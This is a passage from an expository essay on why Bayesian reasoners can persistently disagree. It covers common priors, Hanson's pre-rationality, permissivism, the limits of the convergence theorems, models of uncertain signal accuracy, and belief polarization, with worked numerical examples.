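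Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since axioms often concern situations that never occurred. He proved that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always have the same probabilities when they have the same information. As Hédoin observes, the premise about people with the same information restates the common prior assumption, so the proof will persuade only those who already accept it. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) characterizes versions of the assumption for cases with no earlier stage. That helps answer Gul's complaint that the assumption is meaningless, but rational people don't have to satisfy a condition just because it is meaningful.

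Aumann also thought there was no evidence that people could have different priors and all know it. Hédoin's counterexample is sports betting, where people who have read the same form guides bet on different teams. This example is only suggestive, because bettors may also have private information or enjoy gambling.

### Where priors come from

Even people who let priors vary between individuals usually expect each person to keep the same prior from day to day. Cowen and Hanson ask why. If the reason is that yesterday's self causes today's, then parents and children should also share a prior, and so should all human beings, through their common ancestors. Most people don't want to go that far, and hold that a person's prior may be fixed at conception. Cowen and Hanson doubt that such differences could explain most disputes, because people can hold independent, detailed opinions on far more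 topics than there are bits in human DNA.

However, people could be born believing that they reason better than others, and this one belief would produce disagreement on every topic. Someone with such a prior can accept that they would have thought more highly of their opponent's reasoning if they had been born as the opponent. Under this prior, a person's reliability depends on which of the two they happen to be, not on anything like experience or intelligence. Cowen and Hanson had such priors in mind when they called typical disagreements dishonest.

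Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned the worry about origins into a formal argument. Ordinary models treat everyone's prior as common knowledge, which leaves people unable to wonder how they came to have the priors they have. Hanson therefore gives each person a pre-prior as well. This is a probability distribution that covers both the state of the world and which priors nature might have handed out. He then imposes a consistency requirement, which he calls pre-rationality. If q is a person's pre-prior and p₁ is their own prior, then for any event E

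q(E | everyone has the priors they actually have) = p₁(E)

In other words, a person's prior should be what they would get by starting from the pre-prior and learning which priors everyone received.

Hanson's example is a pair of astronomers who have seen the same data and disagree about whether the universe is open (and infinite) or closed (and finite). Call them Lena and Omar, and suppose that her prior gives 80% to an open universe and his gives 30%. Suppose too that Lena thinks nature assigned these priors by something like a coin toss, which could just as easily have gone the other way. Pre-rationality then requires of her that

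q(open | Lena has 80%, Omar has 30%) = 0.8

q(open | Lena has 30%, Omar has 80%) = 0.3

If the toss had nothing to do with the size of the universe, learning its result would tell her nothing about the universe, and the two left-hand sides would be equal, but one is 0.8 and the other is 0.3. So to keep her prior, Lena must believe that the process that gave it to her somehow depended on the size of the universe. She must also believe that Omar's prior adds no information about the universe to what her own provides. To keep his prior, Omar must believe the same things with the names reversed.

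Hardly anyone believes such things about the sources of human temperament. If optimism is partly genetic, the laws of inheritance give siblings the same chances of receiving the gene, and nobody inherits it because optimism is justified. Hanson thinks the same holds when children pick up attitudes from the adults around them. Some children may get more information from what they see and hear, but that would be a difference in evidence. He concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. He does not assume that people share a pre-prior, since he compares each person's beliefs only with that person's other beliefs.

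The argument depends mainly on the consistency requirement, and critics have concentrated on it. In an exchange in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, one objector expects that they would have held many irrational beliefs if born in the Dark Ages. They regard that imagined self as mistaken, not as someone who had updated correctly on a different date of birth. Hanson agreed that such a person is not pre-rational by his definition. He said he aimed to rule out disagreement among people who all believe that none of them is crazy. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as "not clearly right" but worth careful thought.

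The example of the Dark Ages shows that people can reasonably refuse to treat every possible origin of their beliefs as evidence. It helps Lena less, because she has no reason to think that Omar's origins were worse than her own. If she rejects pre-rationality, she must keep her 80% while admitting that she has it only because of a toss that was irrelevant to the question. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest in disputes between people who regard each other's upbringing and abilities as equally good, and weaker when each side has some independent reason to think that the other's outlook has a faulty source.

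### Permissivism and uniqueness

Philosophers have a parallel debate about belief in general. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim. Applied to credences and to different people, it says that rational people with the same evidence have the same credences, which is a step in the inference from disagreement to values. Permissivists deny Uniqueness. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defends the view that there is sometimes more than one rational way to respond to the same evidence.

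Roger White argued in 2005 that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. In his example, a juror's evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Instead of weighing the evidence, she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If permissivism is right, the resulting belief would fit her evidence as well as one she reached by thinking, yet she would have no reason to expect it to be true.

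Schoenfield's reply relies on epistemic standards, meaning a person's general way of getting from evidence to belief. Someone who trusts her own standards expects the belief she reaches by them to be more accurate than the alternatives, so she has a reason not to let a pill decide what she believes. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this does not solve the problem. One worry is that the standards may be just as arbitrary, because if several sets are rational, a person can ask why she should trust the set she happens to have. On Schoenfield's permissivist view, people who learn that their beliefs come from the community they grew up in, or the school they went to, can often stop worrying about it. Hanson would say they should not let their community's influence set their priors unless they think that community was better placed to find the truth.

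Bayesians also disagree about this. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, contends that both White's arguments against permissive views and his later defence of indifference principles fail. On the other side, *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2023) objects that permissivists have focused so much on finding a counterexample to uniqueness that they have not explained how far the permission extends. Subjective Bayesians in particular need to explain this, because evidence rarely settles a disputed question with certainty and, as Cowen and Hanson point out, if any prior is acceptable then almost any belief is. A permissivist who wants to avoid this conclusion must say which priors are unacceptable. They might, for example, accept a twofold difference in prior odds but reject a 208-fold one.

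*Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (2022) notes that if uniqueness is true, at least one party to every philosophical dispute over shared evidence has responded to that evidence less than rationally. Even then, the disagreement would not show that the parties have different values. A person can respond badly to evidence through carelessness or overconfidence, neither of which is a difference in values.

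### Theorems about the long run

Many Bayesians have hoped to avoid asking which priors are rational, because they thought enough shared evidence makes priors irrelevant. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) quote Savage and two colleagues, who thought people call empirical research objective partly because opinions that differ at first come to merge.

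For example, Petra and Felix might know that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with priors for 60% that are again 0.12% and 20%. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. If the true rate is 60%, a typical run of 100 tosses has 60 heads and 40 tails, which multiplies the odds by about 3,300 and raises Petra's probability to 80% and Felix's to 99.9%. After 200 typical tosses, both are above 99.99%. The ratio between their odds is still 208, but the evidence has multiplied each person's odds by about 11 million, more than 50,000 times that ratio.

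The example relies on identification, which means that unlimited data would show which hypothesis is true. Here the long-run proportion of heads would show this. Savage, the mathematician Joseph Doob, and the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved results of this kind under different conditions. These results all describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

| Result | Conditions | Conclusion |
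|---|---|---|
| Savage (1954) | A finite list of hypotheses with known likelihoods; independent observations; identification; a prior above zero for the truth | Credence in the true hypothesis approaches 1, so people with different priors come to agree about it |
| Doob (1949) | One person's prior over the hypotheses, which may be infinitely many; known likelihoods; independent observations; identification | By the person's own prior, there is a probability of 1 that their credences will converge on the truth |
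| Blackwell and Dubins (1962) | Two people whose joint priors give probability zero to exactly the same events; a shared and growing stream of evidence | Each gives a probability of 1 to their forecasts of all later observations coming together |

Doob's theorem allows for cases in which a person never finds the truth, as long as the person's prior assigns those cases a total probability of zero. Nielsen and Stewart report an objection by the philosopher Clark Glymour that the theorem shows only that a rational Bayesian is certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it. Gordon Belot, another philosopher, considers this certainty a defect of Bayesian theory because it leaves no room for reasonable modesty about one's own chances of finding the truth.

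Blackwell and Dubins require the two joint priors to be mutually absolutely continuous, which means that they give probability zero to exactly the same events. The priors don't have to be close. Credences of 99% and 1% in the same hypothesis satisfy the condition, but credences of one in a million and zero do not.

Their conclusion is about observations, which may not be what people disagree about. Suppose Petra and Felix read a thermometer every day for years. They know that either the local average temperature is 15 degrees and the thermometer is accurate, or the average is 13 degrees and the thermometer reads two degrees too high. Both hypotheses predict the same readings, so every reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no number of readings can identify which hypothesis is true. Petra and Felix can agree perfectly about tomorrow's reading and every later one while their credences that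 the thermometer is faulty remain at 0.12% and 20%.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people often want to know an underlying quantity, such as the temperature, rather than predict an observation, such as a thermometer reading. Economists judging a policy, for example, mainly want to know what it will do, not what estimates other researchers will publish. Evidence can also fail to identify the true hypothesis when people are uncertain how often each hypothesis would produce a given signal.

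### How convergence fails

Two people can disagree forever if one gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. Suppose Karl is certain that a coin is fair, while Nora is 70% confident that it is fair and 30% confident that it lands heads 60% of the time. Every finite sequence of heads and tails is possible on both views, so they can keep updating on the same tosses indefinitely. But Karl gives zero probability to the proportion of heads settling at 60% in the long run, and Nora gives it 30%. If it does settle there, she will become nearly certain that the coin is biased, while he will remain certain that it is fair and attribute the extra heads to chance.

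Nielsen and Stewart prove a general result for such cases. They measure disagreement by the largest difference between the probabilities two people give to any event, so 0 means complete agreement and 1 means that one person is certain of something the other rules out. If the shared evidence would eventually settle every question at issue, then each person, to be coherent, must be certain that their disagreement will tend either to 0 or to 1. In this example, Nora gives 70% to agreement and 30% to total disagreement. Karl, the more dogmatic of the two, has ruled out the bias, so he is certain that they will agree.

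Karl ruled something out, but rational people cannot always avoid doing so. They can give every possibility on a short list some positive probability, but no probability distribution can do this for a continuum of possibilities, such as every length of time that a boxing match might last. Everyone must then give zero probability to something, and different people may give it to different things. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality does not require absolute continuity. They also doubt that we can simply assume communities satisfy it. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about what has zero probability may help to define a scientific community. If it does, members of a community converge by definition, and we cannot learn from this how often real researchers converge.

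A similar problem arises when a person's model is misspecified, meaning that it gives zero probability to the process that produces the data. For example, Nora and Karl are watching a fair coin, but neither considers it possible that the coin is fair. Nora thinks it lands heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and Karl thinks either 40% or 70%. After 1,000 tosses and 500 heads, Nora's odds on 60% over 30% have risen by a factor of about 10²⁹, because 60% is closer to the observed 50%. Karl's odds on 40% over 70% have risen by the same factor. Both have updated correctly on the same tosses, but Nora is now practically certain of 60% and Karl of 40%, and both are wrong.

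The statistician Robert Berk analysed such cases in 1966. Roughly, a person's posterior comes to concentrate on the candidates that fit the data best, but if several fit equally well, it may never settle on one. If Nora's only candidates were 40% and 60%, a fair coin would keep her swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that having candidates close to the truth is not always enough either. When an observation can take infinitely many values, a person can give zero probability only to the true process, and positive probability to others as close to it as one likes, yet still end up with forecasts very different from those of someone who knows the truth. This can happen because very rare observations can have a large effect on the posterior, even though they hardly affect the measure of how close two processes are.

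Nobody would really behave like Nora and Karl for a thousand tosses. After seeing 500 heads, a sensible person would add "fair" to the list of hypotheses. Acemoglu and colleagues make a related criticism of models in which people blame sampling variation for any result outside the range they had allowed for, however large the sample. But conditionalizing can never raise a credence from zero, so someone who adds a hypothesis has gone beyond Bayes' rule and must choose a prior for it. Two people who add the same hypothesis may choose different priors.

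How common such failures are depends on which priors people have. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), the economists Nolan Miller and Chris Sanchirico consider two people with randomly drawn priors who watch an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very broad definition of random drawing, the chance that they will come to agree even about the next digit is zero. With probability one, each is certain of something the other thinks impossible. Real people's priors are not drawn at random from all possible priors, because people have similar brains and have often gone to similar schools. Miller and Sanchirico argue that convergence needs substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs, and that theorists should base these restrictions on evidence about human behaviour instead of presenting them as technical conditions.

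### Limited evidence and one-off events

People who make none of these mistakes can still end up further apart after seeing a finite amount of evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| | Party A, candidate 1 | Party A, candidate 2 | Party B, candidate 3 | Party B, candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's prior | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
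| Second expert's prior | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The experts' credences that party A will win are 5/12 and 7/12, or about 42% and 58%. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks party A has picked its weaker candidate and party B its stronger, and so lowers the credence to 1/3. The second thinks candidate 1 was the strongest of the four, and raises it to 2/3. None of these numbers is extreme. The experts disagree about how likely these primary results were if party A was going to win, because their joint priors differ.

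Petra and Felix do agree about likelihoods, so whether they converge depends only on how much evidence they share. A theorem about limits does not bound how far apart two people can be after a given number of observations. However strong the shared evidence is, some pair of priors would leave people on opposite sides of the question. Suppose they are considering something that will happen at most once, and only four independent pieces of evidence turn up before they have to act. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, so together they multiply the odds by 81. Petra goes from 0.12% to 9%, and Felix from 20% to 95%. They now disagree by 86 percentage points instead of 20, although they have accepted the same evidence and given it the same weight.

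Waiting for the outcome may not show whose prior was better, either. Petra originally put the chance that the event would not happen at 99.88%, and Felix put it at 80%, so if it does not happen, the outcome favours her judgement over his by a factor of only 1.25. If they had made the same forecasts for a hundred similar and independent events and none had happened, the factor would be about four billion. Weather forecasters soon build up a record of that length, but for an event that can happen only once, a single result with a factor of 1.25 may be the only evidence the outcome provides.

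## Uncertainty about what the evidence means

Petra and Felix agreed about how much each observation should count, but people in real disputes are often unsure about that too. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two economists reading a study that finds people's behaviour depends on their peers. The economist who already thought such effects were small is more likely to doubt the data or the method, and so give the study less weight. This can be rational, because an unexpected result is some reason to suspect the method that produced it. Further studies may not settle how reliable the method is or how large the effects are. Two careful Bayesians can see the same endless supply of evidence and never agree, even if both began almost certain how to read it.

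### What an endless sequence can settle

Suppose Petra and Felix want to know whether a well is contaminated. Their priors are again 0.12% and 20%. They share an unlimited supply of test strips that turn red or blue. Normally 70% of strips turn red in contaminated water and 30% in clean water. But both think there is a 10% chance that the factory swapped the dyes, which would reverse those percentages.

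After thousands of tests, 70% of the strips have turned red. Either the well is contaminated and the dyes are right, or the well is clean and the factory swapped the dyes. Petra and Felix both gave the dyes a 90% chance of being right, so the results multiply their odds on contamination by 9, and more tests would add nothing. Petra ends at 1.1% and Felix at 69%. They agree that 70% of future strips will turn red, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem implies, but they still disagree about the well. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, use the same two frequencies to show that people can disagree in this way without thinking every frequency possible, as long as the same frequencies are possible in both states.

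In their general model, the state is A or B, and two people watch a public sequence of signals, each of which is a or b. In each state, a occurs at some fixed rate, but neither person knows the rate. Each person has a prior π for state A and, for each state, a probability density over the possible rates. If the long-run frequency of a turns out to be ρ, the person's credence in A approaches

1 / (1 + [(1 − π) / π] × [f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)])

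The term (1 − π)/π is the prior odds against A. The densities f_B(ρ) and f_A(ρ) measure how strongly the person expected the frequency ρ in state B and in state A. Their ratio is a likelihood ratio for a single observation, the long-run frequency. In the well example, it is 0.1/0.9.

Sampling noise does not appear in the formula. Suppose that r of the first n signals are a. If the rate is p, the probability of that sequence is pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. A person who doesn't know the rate averages this expression over all values of p, weighted by the density for the given state. As n grows, the expression becomes a narrower and narrower spike around p = r/n, so the average comes to depend only on the density at that point and the area under the spike. That area is the same in both states, so it cancels when the person divides one average by the other, leaving only the ratio of the two densities.

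Acemoglu and colleagues mostly assume full support, meaning that each person gives every frequency a positive density in both states. The ratio of the two densities is then never zero or infinite, so nobody becomes completely certain of the state. If two people have the same densities but different priors, endless evidence leaves the gap between their log odds unchanged.

### Expecting to learn and expecting to disagree

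Even slight uncertainty about how accurate the signals are can matter. People who are nearly sure of the signals' accuracy should each end up nearly certain of the true state, but Acemoglu and colleagues show with a simple example that their beliefs may still not be close together.

Ruth's prior for state A is 1/3 and Sam's is 2/3. The signals are 75% accurate if 75% of them are a in state A and 75% are b in state B. Ruth is 99% sure that the accuracy is within a quarter of a percentage point of 75%, and Sam is 99% sure that it is within a quarter of a percentage point of 76%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case every frequency of a is equally likely in either state.

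| Long-run frequency of a | Ruth's final credence in A | Sam's final credence in A | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 33% | over 99.9% | 67 |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 67% | 33 |
| 60% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 25% | under 0.1% | 67% | 67 |
| 24% | 33% | under 0.1% | 33 |

If 75% of the signals are a, Ruth sees what she expected in state A, and her odds on A rise by a factor of about 20,000. Sam expected either 76% or 24%, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to his prior. No frequency convinces both of them. As their doubts and the width of their ranges shrink towards zero, the gap between their beliefs is at least 1/3 at every frequency.

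Ruth is therefore 99% sure that she will learn the state and that Sam will not, while Sam is 99% sure of the reverse. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that each knows any sequence that settles the question for one of them will look uninformative to the other. Ruth gives state B a probability of 2/3, so she expects a final gap of 67 points with probability 2/3 and 33 points with probability 1/3, or 56 points on average. Sam's average is the same. They start only 33 points apart, so both expect shared evidence to widen the gap.

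Ruth and Sam would still disagree if they shared a prior for the state. If both began at 50%, one of them would become nearly certain and the other would stay at 50%. They disagree only because they have different estimates of the accuracy and are slightly unsure of them. If Sam were completely certain that the accuracy was 76%, he would attribute the missing percentage point to chance and conclude, like Ruth, that the state was A. If they had the same estimate and the same doubts about it, the same sequences would convince them both.

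All the evidence is public, so Ruth can work out Sam's final credence and learns nothing when he announces it. Their final credences are common knowledge and still differ. Aumann's theorem allows this because their joint priors differ.

Expecting to disagree can change what people do. Suppose Ruth owns an asset that will pay 1 in state A and nothing in state B, and both she and Sam care only about money. Sam can make her an offer now or after they have seen the signals. Ruth will accept 1/3 today, and Sam values the asset at 2/3, so buying now gives him an expected profit of 1/3. If they both knew the accuracy of the signals, they would later agree about the asset's value and Sam would gain nothing by waiting, so he would buy now. But in the example he expects that whenever A is true, he will become certain of it while Ruth still values the asset at 1/3. His expected profit from waiting is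 therefore about 2/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 4/9, so he postpones the purchase.

### How much doubt it takes

Ruth and Sam's case illustrates a general result. Acemoglu and colleagues start from any model in which people are certain how often each signal occurs in each state, and in which those frequencies differ between states. They then add a little doubt about the frequencies. As the doubt shrinks to nothing, each person's confidence of learning the truth always approaches 100%. But however small the doubt, there is some way of adding it that leaves both people almost certain that their final credences will differ by more than a fixed amount. This could happen to Ruth and Sam even if their estimates were 75% and 75.001%, provided that the ranges around those estimates were narrower than the gap between them.

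The result shows only that some small doubts prevent agreement. In the example, Sam treats 76% as near-conclusive evidence for A but 75% as no evidence at all, which is a strangely sharp change. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider people for whom a higher frequency of a never favours A less than a lower frequency does. Lasting disagreement is then less likely but still possible. With priors of 1/3 and 2/3, each person can still give lasting disagreement a probability of 2/3.

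When a person's probability density falls smoothly on either side of their best estimate, the outcome depends on how quickly it falls in the tails, far from the estimate. Suppose Ruth's best estimate of the accuracy is now 60% and Sam's is 80%, and both have a prior of 50% for A. If the state is A and Ruth is right, 60% of the signals will be a. Sam expected 80% in state A and 20% in state B, so the result is 20 points from his estimate for A and 40 points from that for B. How strongly he then believes A depends on how much less likely he considers a 40-point error than a 20-point one.

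If Sam's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the larger error is about 400 times less likely than the smaller one, and he ends up 99.8% confident in A. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 26 billion times less likely, so his credence moves closer to Ruth's as his doubt shrinks. The normal and exponential distributions both have this property, which Acemoglu and colleagues call rapidly varying tails.

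Now suppose that Sam's density falls in the tails as the inverse square of the distance. An error twice as large is then a quarter as likely, however small his overall doubt becomes. Sam ends at 80% while Ruth approaches 100%, so a gap of 20 points remains. The Pareto distribution and Student's t-distribution both have polynomial tails like these. Someone whose errors are normally distributed but who doesn't know how large they tend to be should use a t-distribution. Heavy tails are therefore natural for someone who doubts the model as well as the numbers in it.

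The size of the lasting gap also depends on how different the estimates are. With the same inverse-square tails but estimates of 75% and 76%, Sam would compare an error of one point with one of 51 points. He would end up 99.96% confident in A, which for most purposes is agreement with Ruth. Acemoglu and colleagues proved in the earlier version of their paper that, when tails are smooth and both people are nearly certain, a large lasting gap requires a substantial difference between their estimates. The smooth case is therefore less dramatic than the first example, but it may be more relevant to real disputes, in which people often have very different ideas of how reliable a method is.

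### Agreement that comes apart

People see only a finite number of signals, so it matters when the disagreement would appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any given number of signals, two people with small enough doubts will probably agree closely for at least that long before their beliefs diverge, provided that they would have agreed if they had no doubts. A short run of signals gives only a rough estimate of the frequency, which both people interpret in much the same way. Their small differences about exact frequencies matter only once the data are precise.

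Returning to the estimates of 75% and 76%, with the sharp ranges and the original priors, suppose that exactly 75% of the signals are a at every stage. Bayes' rule gives approximately these credences in A:

| Signals seen | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 99.98% | 99.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 67% |

Anyone who interviewed them after 100 signals, or even 20,000, would think the matter was settled. Sam changes his mind later because the sample is then large enough to rule out the accuracy he was almost sure of.

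Separation can come much sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues did a calculation with the same priors, setting both the probability of uninformative signals and the width of the ranges to about a thousandth. The expected disagreement starts growing rapidly after about 30 signals. Thirty signals cannot distinguish 75% from 76%, so separation that early requires estimates much further apart.

The mechanism therefore needs many comparable signals, as in medical testing or opinion polling, though not infinitely many. When people have only four or five pieces of evidence about a one-time event, they can't measure a long-run frequency. Their differences then remain for the simpler reason that their initial views about what each piece means are largely untested.

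### When more evidence should raise doubts

The argument relies on people being willing to doubt what the signals mean. If they are, a signal that favours a hypothesis can stop favouring it when it occurs too often. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who must decide on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal count in the candidate's favour, and five would count for more. But if the candidate had 2,000 more, the president would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

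In their other example, inspectors visit a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residues at one site are strong evidence of a programme, and residues at three sites might seem conclusive. But if the inspectors find residues everywhere they look, they should suspect the instruments or the local geology.

A person who is certain of the signals' accuracy cannot reason like this and, like Karl with his coin, must attribute every surprise to chance. The examples are good reasons to reject that kind of certainty. They give less support to the idea that people will disagree, because almost everyone would doubt the journal after 2,000 papers. People disagree when they start to doubt at different points. If one president becomes suspicious at 20 papers and another at 200, they will judge a candidate with 100 papers differently, and both may be reasonable.

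Full support also requires people to allow that a signal might point the wrong way. If both are certain that the signals are right more than half the time, and neither rules out any accuracy above one half, they will agree in the long run. But even if both are sure of the direction, they can still disagree if they rule out different frequencies. Suppose two inspectors agree that a detector sounds in at least 75% of tests when nuclear material is present. One thinks it sounds in up to 25% of tests when there is none, and the other is certain that the figure is at most 0.1%. It sounds in 20% of a very large number of tests. The first inspector becomes certain that there is no material. The second had ruled out a true rate of 20% in either case, so must attribute the result to chance. That result is less improbable if material is present, so the second inspector becomes certain that it is. Acemoglu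 and colleagues calculate that such total disagreement is possible whenever the second inspector's upper limit for false alarms is below about 1.2%.

### Judging a source by what others do

People often see what others decide without seeing their evidence. Huang (2024), in *Learning about informativeness*, asks whether an observer can then tell if that evidence was informative. In the model, people choose one after another between two actions, one of which is correct. Each sees all the earlier choices and receives one private signal. The signals all come from a single source, and nobody knows whether it is informative or pure noise.

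An observer who saw people's signals would eventually find out whether the source is informative. Whether an observer who sees only their choices can find out depends on how often noise produces extreme signals. Suppose informative signals are normally distributed with variance 1 around +1 or −1, depending on which action is correct, and noise is normally distributed around 0. Everyone starts out thinking the two actions equally likely to be correct, so people lose nothing by acting as if their signals were informative. If the noise has a variance above 1, extreme signals keep breaking up any consensus, and the observer learns from the endless switching that the source is worthless. If the variance is below 1, people settle on one action and stay with it, much as they would if the source were informative.

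In that second case, people with an informative source all end up choosing the correct action but never become sure that it is correct. Everyone in Huang's model has the same prior, but the result shows how a difference in priors about the source could last. Two historians who disagree about whether a profession ever had good evidence for a standard practice may learn little from the fact that everyone adopted it.

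### Different lists of what matters

Ruth and Sam consider the same possibilities but give them different probabilities. People can also disagree about which facts are worth considering. In *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson 2020), each person has a model, which is a list of the variables they think are relevant to some event. To predict a share price, one analyst looks at the company's debts and sales, another studies charts of past prices, and an astrologer consults the zodiac. Mailath and Samuelson assume that they all have a common prior and that each has learned from an unlimited record how often the event occurs for every combination of the variables on their own list.

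In one example, adapted here to shares, a fundamental analyst thinks only low debt matters and a chartist thinks only a recent price rise matters. Shares with both features, only low debt, only a recent price rise, and neither are equally common.

| Low debt? | Recent rise? | Actual chance that the price goes up | Fundamental analyst's credence | Chartist's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 56% | 50% |
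| Yes | No | 25% | 56% | 56% |
| No | Yes | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| No | No | 87.5% | 50% | 56% |

The fundamental analyst has averaged correctly over all the companies with low debt, and the chartist over all those with a recent price rise. Sharing what they know changes neither opinion, because each regards the other's fact as irrelevant and it carries no information about their own fact. When debt is low and the price has been rising, they remain at 56% and 50%. Someone who used both facts would say 87.5%, and no average of their opinions would come close to that. They agree in the middle two rows, but both are badly wrong there.

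These analysts fall short of the Bayesian ideal because they disregard a fact that would improve their predictions. Mailath and Samuelson defend them by arguing that nobody can consider everything. The list of possible variables is endless, any finite set of data fits infinitely many models, and people can always attribute an anomaly to something they didn't measure. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professional forecasters who predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014. The forecasters seemed to update much as Bayesians would, but they used different models and kept to them despite knowing that others disagreed, especially outside crisis years. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén inferred this from the forecasts and did not directly observe how the forecasters reasoned.

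Mailath and Samuelson's assumptions rule out some patterns of belief that arbitrary priors would allow. In their model, anyone who becomes certain is right, so two people who exchange opinions cannot end up like the two inspectors, with one certain that the event will happen and the other certain that it won't.

Mailath and Samuelson prove that people with different models can still reach similar beliefs when their models make highly correlated predictions or come to share enough of the variables that matter. People need not have the same information, as long as they interpret what they have in a sufficiently similar way. Two analysts who both follow debts, sales and price trends can therefore reach nearly the same forecast, even if one of them also considers something irrelevant, such as horoscopes.

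## When the same evidence moves people in opposite directions

The detectives Alice and Bob moved in opposite directions on the same handwriting because they disagreed about its likelihood ratio. Two people who agree on the ratio cannot move in opposite directions, whether away from each other or toward each other. If one starts at 80% and the other at 20%, no single piece of evidence whose ratio they agree on can bring the first down and the second up.

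Two people can agree completely about how a piece of evidence comes about and still have different likelihood ratios for the hypothesis they are arguing over, so the same evidence can rationally move them in opposite directions. Psychologists have often concluded instead that such polarization is irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, quote two who could not imagine any sound strategy for using evidence that would produce it.

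### Questions with more than two answers

Many disputes are about a quantity, such as how much a new bypass will reduce a town's traffic. In 2007, the economists Avinash Dixit and Jörgen Weibull proposed a strict definition of polarization for such cases. One person's beliefs are higher than another's if, for every level, the first person thinks the quantity is at least as likely to exceed that level as the second person does, and more likely for at least one level. Two people polarize if the one with the higher beliefs moves up in this sense and the other moves down. Dixit and Weibull showed that this cannot happen in a standard model where priors and measurement errors follow normal distributions.

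Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, proved that it cannot happen with any other signal either. They assume that the quantity has a finite number of possible values, that both people give positive credence to the same ones, and that they agree how likely the signal is at each value. If both then use Bayes' rule, they cannot polarize, whatever their preferences. (The same economists show that people who dislike unknown probabilities can polarize, but such people depart from Bayes' rule.)

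Their proof relies on a property of the rule. Before seeing the signal, a person gives it an overall probability, which is the average of its likelihoods at the different values, weighted by the person's credences in those values. Seeing the signal raises the person's credence in a value if the signal's likelihood there is above this average, and lowers it if the likelihood is below.

Now suppose the lower person moves down and the higher person moves up. The lower person's credence in the smallest value cannot have fallen and their credence in the largest cannot have risen, so the signal must be at least as likely at the smallest value as at the largest. The higher person's move requires the reverse. Both can be true only if the signal is equally likely at the two ends and this likelihood equals each person's average likelihood for the signal, so neither has changed their credence in either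 end value. The same reasoning then applies to the second-smallest value, the third, and so on, so neither person has moved at all.

The theorem is easy to misread because people's best estimates can still move apart. Suppose a study of the bypass rules out a 20% reduction in traffic, because the size of the reduction depends entirely on whether lorries will use the new road.

| | 10% reduction | 20% reduction | 30% reduction | Average estimate |
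|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter, before | 40% | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| Doubter, after | 80% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Enthusiast, before | 10% | 50% | 40% | 23% |
| Enthusiast, after | 20% | 0% | 80% | 26% |

A survey that asked for a single number would show the gap doubling from 6 points to 12. But the doubter now considers a 30% reduction twice as likely as before, so their beliefs have not moved down in Dixit and Weibull's sense. Dixit and Weibull offered examples that they thought showed polarization with other kinds of signal, but Baliga and colleagues point out that only the means or medians move apart in those examples.

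### A second unknown

Jern and colleagues found a way around the impossibility that works even when people agree about how the evidence arises. For example, two colleagues might see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is in the stronger position. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player. The other believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is the better player.

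The colleagues have the same understanding of chess. Suppose both think that white will be ahead 80% of the time if the better player has white, and 20% of the time otherwise. Neither figure says anything about Smith until a person adds a credence about who has which colour. If H is the hypothesis that Smith is better, D is the position on the board and V is the claim that Smith has white, then

P(D | H) = P(D | H, V) × P(V | H) + P(D | H, not-V) × P(not-V | H)

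A colleague who is 90% confident that Smith has white assigns the evidence a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if Smith is better and 0.26 if Jones is, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. For a colleague who is 10% confident, the two probabilities are swapped and the ratio is about 0.35. If both began 50% confident that Smith is better, the first ends at 74% and the second at 26%.

To find out when this can happen, Jern and colleagues drew problems as networks, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. They assumed that two people agree on all the arrows and conditional probabilities, and can differ only in their credences about the variables with no arrows leading into them. The networks with three variables then fall into two families.

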